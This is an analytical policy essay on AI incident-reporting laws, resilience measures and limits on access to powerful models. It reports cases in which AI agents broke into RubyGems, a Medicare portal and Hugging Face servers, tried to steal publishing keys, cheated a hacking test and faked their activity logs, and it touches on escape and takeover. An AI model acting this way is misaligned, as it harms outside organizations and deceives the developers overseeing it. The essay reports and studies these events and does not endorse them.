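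The public learned who was responsible in September, about four months later. Nightingale Collective, a nonprofit, traced the uploads to OpenAI's agents, partly because hundreds of the uploads had "oai" in their name or author field. The group said it understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about its role, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. OpenAI then confirmed its agents' involvement but said they had been using RubyGems for "benign tasks". Nightingale also reported that the agents had tried to steal the keys that let users publish software, though RubyGems found no evidence that they had succeeded. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to fully resolve the difference between these accounts.

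This case strengthens Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to news-based databases. Journalists can report a cyberattack while it is happening without knowing that AI is involved. An editor who recorded the RubyGems attack in May would have had no reason to classify it as an AI incident.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November:

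- On June 19, the agent retrieved public and non-public data from the portal.
- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, during a review of billions of past runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- On September 11, about 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff read it.
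- On September 15, they confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and he announced it on September 24. He complained about OpenAI's delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. The defense minister said the portal held only aggregated data, though Australia still considered the breach serious.

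OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia. For up to 54 of those days, it apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before notifying Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days, but a law could shorten the 54 days only by making developers monitor their agents more closely.

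OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on July 11. They were taking a test of hacking ability and broke in to look for the answers. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

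Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack had affected it. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI didn't realize its own agents were the attackers until July 20. OpenAI (2026) announced this on July 21.

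The company therefore disclosed its role within about a day of understanding it. The more serious delay came earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI concluded in its August report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

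These three cases became public because a victim, a nonprofit or OpenAI itself disclosed them. There were probably others. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

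### Whether the laws would have required a report

Data breach laws usually require the organization that held the data to report the breach. They don't help when that organization hasn't noticed anything, as with Services Australia. The newer AI laws require the developer to report, but they differ in what triggers this requirement.

| Law | Events that trigger a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
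| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
| New York RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents, with a final definition close to California's | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | State government |
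| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay", or between 2 and 15 days for companies that signed the code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident clearly excludes the Hugging Face attack. Nobody was killed or physically injured, and no published account suggests damage near the law's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The provision on deception comes closer to covering it. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Mission Local, independent investigators later found that the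 agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so it is arguable whether the test was also meant to produce deception of OpenAI. It is also arguable how much the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the independent investigators published their detailed findings 16 days later. If the deception provision applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, its report would have been due on August 4. The public would not have seen it, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

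New York's law gives developers much less time. Had it been in force, a report on the Hugging Face attack would have been due around July 23. But the amendments that the governor negotiated brought the law's wording close to SB 53's, so officials would probably face the same doubts about deception, and the deadline would not apply if the attack fell outside the law's definition.

It is harder to judge whether European law required OpenAI to report the attack. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most powerful general-purpose models, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI said the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype it never planned to release, so the duty would seem not to cover it. But the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a regulator could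 argue that the duty covered that model even during an internal test.

The AI Office would still have to decide that the attack was serious enough. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and the other harms in the act's definition don't clearly fit. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, is more specific and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If the attack counts as such a breach, OpenAI's report to the AI Office would have been due by about July 25.

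So none of the three laws clearly required a report, although a regulator could argue that each did. State legislators had twice passed broader rules. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a critical failure of the developer's controls or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had very similar language, and neither bill required anyone to have been hurt.

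State Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It might also have required an earlier warning. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after they learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the June 27 alert met that standard, OpenAI's report would have been due on June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The report would have given officials a chance to ask questions, though they might not have understood it or acted on it in time. OpenAI's own staff had seen the alert and had not stopped the test.

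OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal, described in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would address OpenAI's failure to notice the Medicare breach for 54 days. It would probably also cover the attack on Hugging Face and the attempted theft of RubyGems users' keys. It would not cover the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, because this part of the proposal protects third parties. Developers also have to report the incidents they detect, or they will again be the only ones who know about them.

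### Near misses and events inside a company

Safety advocates have a strong reason to want reports on near misses and internal events, because they think waiting for demonstrated harm could mean acting too late. A failed escape during testing may be the best evidence they will get. In their view, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems should be reported even if it harmed no one outside the company.

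Before the 2026 attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor paid less attention to developers' internal tests, but their support for early warning systems and adverse event reporting is consistent with a reporting rule that covers near misses. Medical regulators already collect reports on malfunctions that hurt nobody, so such a rule can be justified without a theory of superintelligence.

The camps are likely to disagree more about what a report should contain. AI as Normal Technology attributes the emphasis on models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend largely to the AI safety community, and the emphasis on negligent security to cybersecurity practitioners. It argues that both groups have made important points. If unintended goals are the main problem, investigators need to know what the agents did and how they reasoned, but if the main problem is negligent security, they need to know which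 precautions the company took and who decided to continue after a warning.

The independent inquiry into the Hugging Face attack answered only one of these questions. OpenAI gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to records from June 26 through July 13. They examined the agents' behavior in detail but agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their findings were valuable to people studying misaligned models, but a regulator could not determine from them whether someone at OpenAI should have stopped the test in May. A company is unlikely to volunteer both kinds of information, but a legal duty to report could require them.

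Requiring a report for every near miss would make the few important ones hard to find, because developers deliberately provoke bad behavior to study it, and a large company may run millions of tests. Companies might also test less to avoid the paperwork. A narrower rule would require a report only when an agent leaves its test environment, gains access to a system without permission, or interferes with the developer's monitoring. That rule would have covered the events of May and June 2026.

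### Everyday harms

A reporting system designed around AI agents escaping control would still miss the harms that skeptics consider most common, such as a landlord's screening program rejecting thousands of suitable tenants or a chatbot repeatedly giving patients bad advice. SB 53 also directs the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. But the same definition of a critical safety incident applies to reports from the public and from developers, so a tenant's rejection would not qualify.

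One argument for including these cases is that the same flaw can cause both everyday and catastrophic harm. If users can bypass a model's safety rules with simple prompts, a teenager might do so to make fake sexual images, and a terrorist might do so to get help with a weapon. Reports about the images could alert a regulator to the flaw before anyone used it for something worse. Safety advocates who want early warnings have some reason to care about everyday incidents.

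Still, handling every incident report in one office could harm both camps' interests. An agent attacking a hospital needs attention within hours, while a pattern of discrimination may emerge only after someone compares thousands of decisions. If California's emergency staff received every chatbot complaint, they could easily overlook a warning like OpenAI's June alert.

The European Union uses separate incident-reporting channels. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, including breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Reports on the most powerful general-purpose models go to the AI Office. This division is sensible, but because the EU's high-risk rules have been delayed, the channel for reporting discrimination will start later than the one for frontier models.

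Separate offices could still use a common form and share what they learn, much as the AI Incident Database records chatbots' bad advice alongside cyberattacks. But the offices would need different rules about who reports incidents. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, so the employer would have to check its hiring results and report any serious disparity. The AI developer often can't do this, because it doesn't see whom the employer hires.

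They would also need different rules about publication, because publicity helps people respond to discrimination but can help attackers exploit an unrepaired security flaw. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, without identifying the companies. That may be enough for a legislator deciding whether the law works, but an employer choosing between two hiring programs would need to know which one had failed.

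## Resilience as the main defense

In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their overarching approach to catastrophic risks from AI, ahead of any rule about who may build or use powerful models. They want governments to put far more effort into repairing security flaws in software, and to start before an attack. A report about a flaw in a hospital's software doesn't protect the hospital until someone repairs it.

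### Four ways to govern a risky technology

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from two legal scholars at Arizona State University. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, describe four ways to govern a new technology. Under risk analysis, regulators estimate a danger in advance and reduce it to an acceptable level. Under precaution, they restrict the technology until someone shows that it is safe. Liability makes those who cause harm pay for it. Resilience is the capacity of a system to limit harm and recover from it. Marchant and Stevens arrange the four in a grid, with an example of where each should take the lead:

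| | Lets the technology go ahead | Restricts or penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm occurs | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm occurs | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (an accident with a self-driving car) |

Before a storm, an electricity company needs to prepare to limit how many homes lose power and to reconnect those homes quickly. Resilience includes both. Marchant and Stevens list many tools for building resilience to harm from new technologies, including stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls, "kill switches" that disable a harmful machine, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

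Narayanan and Kapoor think that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because a system's risks are so hard to determine before people use it. A laboratory can test a new chemical on cells and animals, but it can't reproduce everything millions of people will do with a general-purpose model. They think liability works better, though it may discourage useful products, and victims may be unable to prove what caused their injuries. Marchant and Stevens illustrate this difficulty with carbon nanotubes, tiny fibers that many manufacturers use. Someone whose lungs were damaged by nanotubes might not know which company's product she had inhaled, and the company might no longer exist by the time she fell ill. A victim of AI-assisted fraud could have similar trouble showing which model the criminal used.

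Marchant and Stevens limit resilience to measures that take effect once harm has begun. The skeptics, Narayanan and Kapoor, also include measures that prevent a shock from causing harm at all. For example, the theft of a powerful model would do less damage if hospitals had already fixed the flaws the model could exploit. This broader definition is sensible, but it makes resilience easier to argue for because it includes a good deal of ordinary prevention.

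Marchant and Stevens are also less committed to resilience than Narayanan and Kapoor. They want regulators to combine all four approaches, and they think the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. In 2017, they chose AI as their example for resilience partly because they considered the danger from superintelligence "diffuse and distant". A safety advocate who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept their whole framework and classify AI as a case for precaution instead.

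### The four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience measures into four groups:

- Measures to protect the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labor markets.
- Measures to build knowledge and institutions, such as research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation, and better public understanding of AI.
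- Direct protections, such as early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to use AI, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures to spread power over AI more widely, such as promoting competition and open models, making AI widely available for defense, and having several regulators instead of one.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes the first three groups as no-regret policies, which help whichever camp is right. For example, a trustworthy newspaper helps a city deal with both a fake video of its mayor and a flood.

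Unlike other resilience measures, spreading power over AI could make a superintelligence harder to control. A hospital that can run an open model on its own computers depends less on any one company, but if the model were a superintelligence, each copy would be another system to keep under control. Competing regulators might also fail to agree on an emergency shutdown in time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend these measures only cautiously.

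The last two groups can overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor count incentives for defenders to adopt AI among the no-regret policies but put making AI widely available for defense in the riskier group, and one government program could easily do both. Suppose that under such a program, a power company lets an AI agent repair the software that runs its grid. The agent can fix flaws quickly, but it also has access that a hostile system could exploit. The program would be closer to a no-regret policy if the company limited what the agent could change and had an engineer approve each repair.

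### Defending computer systems

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor use the early internet as their main precedent. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by making browsers and operating systems safer, testing their code automatically, and getting better at distributing patches (updates that repair flaws). Many also introduced bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report a flaw instead of exploiting it. Governments didn't respond by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor think government help might have reduced the damage during the worst years.

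Narayanan and Kapoor now want similar protection for organizations that can't easily afford it, such as schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government agencies. One measure is AI-assisted red teaming. For example, with a hospital's permission, a security team could use AI to search the hospital's network for weaknesses as an attacker would. The team would check which weaknesses were real, and the hospital or its suppliers would repair the most dangerous ones first. Narayanan and Kapoor also want bug bounties to cover more than technology companies' products. A flaw in software that a small firm sells to school districts could affect thousands of children, but the firm may have no money to reward whoever finds it.

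AI companies have begun to help defenders, for instance through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants. Narayanan and Kapoor call these efforts important but insufficient. Most schools have no specialist who could use a powerful model even if a company offered it for free.

Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. CyberScoop reported on a Verizon study of how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws that the US government lists as known targets of attackers. In 2025 they fully patched only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's explanation was that organizations often have too many flaws to patch and too little time. Doubts about whether the danger was real can't explain the delay, because criminals or spies had already exploited these flaws.

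A program that paid only for better AI searches for software flaws could therefore lengthen the backlog of unfixed ones. Many organizations probably also need staff to install patches and money to replace equipment that its maker no longer supports. AI may help write and test patches, but a hospital still has to choose a time when it can safely take a scanner or records system out of service.

### Defending against biological attacks

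Besides information, someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, specialized equipment, and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make these harder to acquire, which would help prevent attacks whether the information came from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms, check the customer's identity, and refuse suspicious orders. Narayanan and Kapoor want better screening, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and AI tools to assess the risk of new compounds. They also suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that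 governments can find gaps before attackers do.

Screening has weaknesses. An attacker may look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or divide an order among several companies so that no single piece looks dangerous. A design unlike any known pathogen may pass a check against a list of known ones. Several imperfect defenses can still work well together if an attacker has to get past all of them.

Suppose an attacker must get past DNA screening, controls on materials and the difficulty of laboratory work, and each independently stops 80 percent of attempts (the numbers are invented). Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of attempts succeed, so ten attempts would produce 0.08 successful attacks on average. If AI encouraged ten times as many people to try, the average would rise to 0.8. Raising each defense to 90 percent would bring it back down to 0.1, close to the original 0.08.

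The example supports the skeptics' approach if AI mainly increases the number of attempts, but much less so if AI helps attackers get past the defenses. A model that could guide a beginner through laboratory work and also redesign a pathogen to evade screening would weaken two defenses at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, and that existing defenses will also be effective against attackers who use AI. The second claim is reasonable for storeroom locks, but experts would have to keep testing whether it remains true of screening.

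### Diffusion and safety nets

Slow adoption of AI leaves schools and hospitals exposed, so resilience depends partly on helping them use it sooner. In his slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarizes his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." On another slide, he advises them to promote diffusion instead of innovation. A government that followed this advice would focus less on helping companies invent more capable models and more on helping people use existing ones.

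The 2025 essay cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that these differences strongly affect their growth and power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in the "complements" of automation, meaning things that become more valuable as machines do more. These include worker training, AI literacy, digitized public records and a reliable electricity supply. Private companies tend to spend too little on them because everyone benefits, including competitors.

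Regulation can speed up the spread of a technology by clarifying what is legal. The US ESIGN Act of 2000 gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped people trust online transactions. After the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016, the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. But a badly designed rule can discourage harmless uses. If a law treats all AI in insurance as high-risk, it burdens software that reads scanned forms as well as software that denies claims.

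Governments also have to decide how quickly to use AI themselves. New York City introduced a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and such failures make the public trust an agency less. Excessive caution is also harmful, because people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare. If the government offers nothing better, they are left with advice for which no official is accountable.

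Some people could lose their jobs sooner if AI diffuses faster, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor also call for stronger safety nets. They want governments to share AI's benefits more equally and compensate those who lose from automation. They suggest taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has already harmed. They also suggest having regulators oversee mandatory negotiations between AI companies and publishers, which currently have little bargaining power.

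The right amount of compensation depends on how many people lose work, and the two camps' forecasts differ enormously. A legislature could avoid choosing between the forecasts by making benefits automatically more generous when unemployment rises. This would cost little if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about jobs, and the program would already be in place if they are wrong.

### Similar proposals from the safety side

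Many people who take catastrophic AI risks seriously have reached similar conclusions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between changing AI and changing the society around it. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a company can teach its employees to recognize AI-written scams. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, in which governments try to reduce emissions and also prepare for the warming they fail to prevent.

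They divide adaptation into avoidance, defense and remedy, according to how far a harmful event has progressed. Suppose a criminal wants to use AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's employees into giving him access to secret designs:

1. Avoidance makes the attempt less likely. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can threaten credible punishment.
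2. Defense makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer can warn employees about suspicious emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens a sensitive file.
3. Remedy limits the damage if the criminal gets in anyway. Some of the files on the company's servers could be deliberately false, so that whoever buys the stolen designs can't trust them.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, and putting them into practice. Their argument for it resembles the skeptics'. By one estimate, the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a government that relied on supervising every developer would have to supervise smaller and smaller ones, and eventually perhaps individual citizens.

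But they would keep safeguards on models and use adaptation to complement them. They also apply adaptation to a danger that Narayanan and Kapoor consider less likely, a gradual loss of control as institutions hand important decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. They suggest that regulators could limit automation in high-stakes roles until a system has proved trustworthy, require human oversight and audits, and remove AI decision-makers that cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they expect organizations to require that AI work reliably on less important tasks first.

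Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, focuses more on timing. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that the first model with a dangerous capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Governments can't keep a given capability scarce forever, so they should prepare before it spreads. She calls the time they have to do this an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available.

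A government can lengthen the buffer by using better forecasts to start it sooner. Some AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, and the results can show that a threat is approaching. A government can also make the buffer last longer by modestly delaying when a capability becomes widely available. Toner supports such delays but opposes trying to restrict access indefinitely.

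Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on preventing someone from making a biological weapon. Toner also supports DNA screening, but she adds faster outbreak detection, stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, and factories that can expand vaccine production quickly. These additions would help if prevention failed or if a pandemic arose naturally. She offers them as a sketch and says she isn't an expert in biosecurity.

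Toner and the skeptics now hold similar views on delay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that government evaluations before a release could give defenders more time if done well. Toner suspects that many people who publicly call for permanent restrictions really want a delay of a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about terrorists. If she is right, some of the public dispute comes from safety advocates defending a policy they don't want.

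Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed another version in 2023, called defensive acceleration or "d/acc". He argued that societies should speed up technologies that favor defenders over attackers, such as vaccines and secure software. Bernardi and colleagues cite him when they urge governments to encourage AI companies to build defensive systems and share them. Defensive acceleration is meant to give defenders better tools to use in the time a buffer provides. However, defensive technologies are hard to recognize in advance. For example, a company can use a program that finds software flaws to protect its own code, but a criminal can use the same program to attack someone else's.

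### How much time defenders have

The gap between closed and open models roughly measures the buffer. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into an index of capability. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

For each day in that period, Epoch's researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which no closed model was significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated simulations. Requiring the open model to have a higher estimated score would lengthen the average gap to six months. The true gap may also be larger than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes don't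 release their best closed models.

An average across many skills may not be a good measure of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The longer estimate came from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a model had to complete 32 steps that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

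The open models were also cheaper to run and seldom refused. A long run on one of these networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, though more attempts won't help much if a weaker model always gets stuck at the same step. The simulated networks had no people or software defending them, so the results don't show that the models could break into a well-protected company. AISI also cautions that the gap may change after the large improvement in closed models in April 2026.

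An invented example shows how much a few months could matter. Suppose a new closed model can find a certain type of flaw. Defenders start using it immediately, and attackers get an open model with the same ability four months later. Organizations repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. The share of systems still exposed when attackers get the open model is (1/2)^(t/h), where t is the defenders' head start in months and h is the time it takes to repair half of the remaining systems. In this example, that share is a quarter.

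| Half-life of unpatched systems | Exposed after four months | Exposed after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 25% | 18% |
| One month | 6% | 3% |

An extra month of delay reduces the exposed share from 25 to 18 percent. Repairing systems twice as fast reduces it to 6 percent, the same as four extra months of delay would. With these numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor are right to put repair first. But the comparison doesn't account for how hard each improvement would be. An AI company might agree to delay one release, while faster repair requires work by thousands of organizations. Toner's approach would combine the extra month with the faster repair, leaving 3 percent exposed.

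Earlier warnings, like delay, give defenders more time. If officials foresaw the capability three months before the closed model appeared, and organizations began repairs then, defenders would have seven months in total, and about 9 percent of systems would remain exposed. This assumes that defenders know what to repair before they have the new model, which is plausible when a hospital is running obsolete software but not when only the new model can find the flaw.

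The formula is also optimistic because it implies that organizations eventually repair almost everything. Verizon's median of 43 days is quicker than the two-month half-life in the example, but organizations never fully repaired many of the flaws it studied. If a fifth of systems can't be patched and the rest follow the two-month half-life, 40 percent are still exposed after four months. Patching the rest twice as fast lowers that only to 25 percent. A government in that situation would have to replace old equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

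Attackers may not wait for an open model, because they can steal a closed one or bypass its safeguards through the company's ordinary service. Defenders may also start late, because schools normally get access to powerful models long after large technology companies do. The four-month gap is best understood as the time well-equipped defenders have if a company's safeguards work.

### Where resilience may fail

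Some attacks may have no adequate defense. A hospital can restore its computers from backups, but nobody can reverse the deaths from a new contagious disease, which could spread faster than factories can produce a vaccine. This is why Marchant and Stevens chose the modification of flu viruses as their example of when to use precaution. Toner concedes that adaptation might not prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very quickly, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

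Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that an attacker still needs materials and equipment, whatever he learns from a model. That is a good reason to control materials, but it doesn't show that such controls will stop an attack. In Marchant and Stevens's framework, strong resilience measures are what justify less precaution, so a government would normally build and test the defenses before relaxing restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to promote open models while the defenses are still weak. To justify this, they also need to argue that restrictions on AI would fail anyway.

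Resilience may not be enough against strong AGI, the two camps' term for AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, but faster and cheaper. Resilience gives people time to notice a danger, choose a response and carry it out, but a hostile system that could invent new attacks every day might overwhelm institutions that need months for each response. A kill switch would help only if the system couldn't disable it or copy itself elsewhere first. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves.

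Ordinary precautions would still make a takeover harder. An AI system can't easily shut down a hospital that has its own generator and keeps paper copies of its most important records. Defenders could also use AI systems that are as fast as the attacker, but they would have to trust those systems to act as intended. That requires alignment, the defense that Narayanan and Kapoor least want to rely on. Their resilience program would therefore protect much better against criminals who use AI than against strong AGI, which they do not expect.

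The more immediate problem is that governments have done little to build resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested" and leaves open how policymakers should fund and evaluate them. It also says it is uncertain whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the US government's record as underwhelming, even on measures that both camps support.

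They blame the fact that resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to get information quickly to thousands of schools and hospitals. Restricting an AI company may take only a presidential order, and the burden falls mainly on the company that creates the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want to improve ordinary policymaking instead, but they acknowledge that decades of accumulated procedures and vetoes have made the federal government bad at it.

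This weakens their case, because they reject restrictions on AI partly for being impractical, and a plan that depends on a government acting much more competently than usual has practical problems too. Some precedents are encouraging. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work on protecting critical infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding flaws. Climate policy suggests that governments can fund adaptation alongside prevention, since the OECD estimates that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation.

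Cyber defenses are also useful when only some organizations adopt them. A city that pays for backup systems at one hospital protects that hospital's patients even if Congress never acts. But governments can't rely on DNA screening until rules cover every supplier, preferably in every country, because an attacker may need only one supplier that accepts every order.

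## Restricting access to powerful AI

Restrictions on AI have much the same weakness as DNA screening, because an attacker needs only one developer who publishes a capable model or lets thieves copy it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this weakness defeats nearly every nonproliferation policy. Many safety advocates would keep some restrictions anyway, even if they work only for a while. The two camps disagree more sharply about restricting access than about any other policy.

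### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case in their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and extended it in May 2026. It comes down to five premises:

1. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods in full.
2. Training costs keep falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Even today's costs are no obstacle to a national government or a rich company.
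3. Enforcement must therefore grow harsher. Criminals can ignore a license requirement, and watching large data centers achieves little once a small one is enough.
4. Restrictions concentrate the market. If many products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.
5. A leak or a technical breakthrough then finds society unprepared, because it relied on the restriction and neglected its other defenses.

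If all five claims are true, nonproliferation delays the danger briefly and makes it worse when it arrives. Safety advocates have a serious reply to each claim.

### Chips as a physical bottleneck

Developing a frontier model takes many advanced chips as well as the knowledge of how to train it. David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, makes this argument in Mattila's interview with him, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He says giant data centers, recent chips and the means of making them are "extremely concentrated", so governments could pause or eliminate them without taking away people's phones and laptops. Freethink's *Governing AGI* cites an estimate that Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend 910B are about four years behind Nvidia's best, but warns that the gap might not last.

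Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has any physical bottleneck comparable to uranium, arguing that rivals can match the best models within months. Chips are a serious obstacle to building the most capable model first, but a much smaller one to catching up, as DeepSeek showed. Chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run, so a country with a tenth of its rival's chips might build an equally good model but run far fewer copies of it. That limit matters a great deal in a military contest, but hardly at all to a criminal who needs only one copy.

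The objection that costs fall is harder to answer. The price of GPT-3's performance apparently fell tenfold in two years. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in four years and $1 million in six. A licensing law for only the largest training runs would no longer cover it. The government could lower the law's threshold and supervise universities and small firms, or it could let older capabilities spread and watch only the newest. The second choice gives up on keeping any capability scarce for long, but it still provides the time to adapt that Toner wants.

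Krueger largely agrees with the skeptics about enforcement. He told Mattila that a rule requiring people to make the important decisions themselves would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because people can run AI software at home and an open version of a new system tends to appear within about a year. He proposes targeting the chips before anyone has the dangerous system.

Even that might not keep ordinary computers unrestricted forever. A post that readers debated on Astral Codex Ten suggested that a world close to that point would modify phone and laptop chips so they couldn't train AI. One reader replied that old server hardware eventually becomes cheap enough to run at home, and objected strongly to computers that limit what their owners can do. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the direction of enforcement. But it could take many years to reach people's homes,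 and someone who mainly fears the next ten years might accept that.

### Whether to allow open weights

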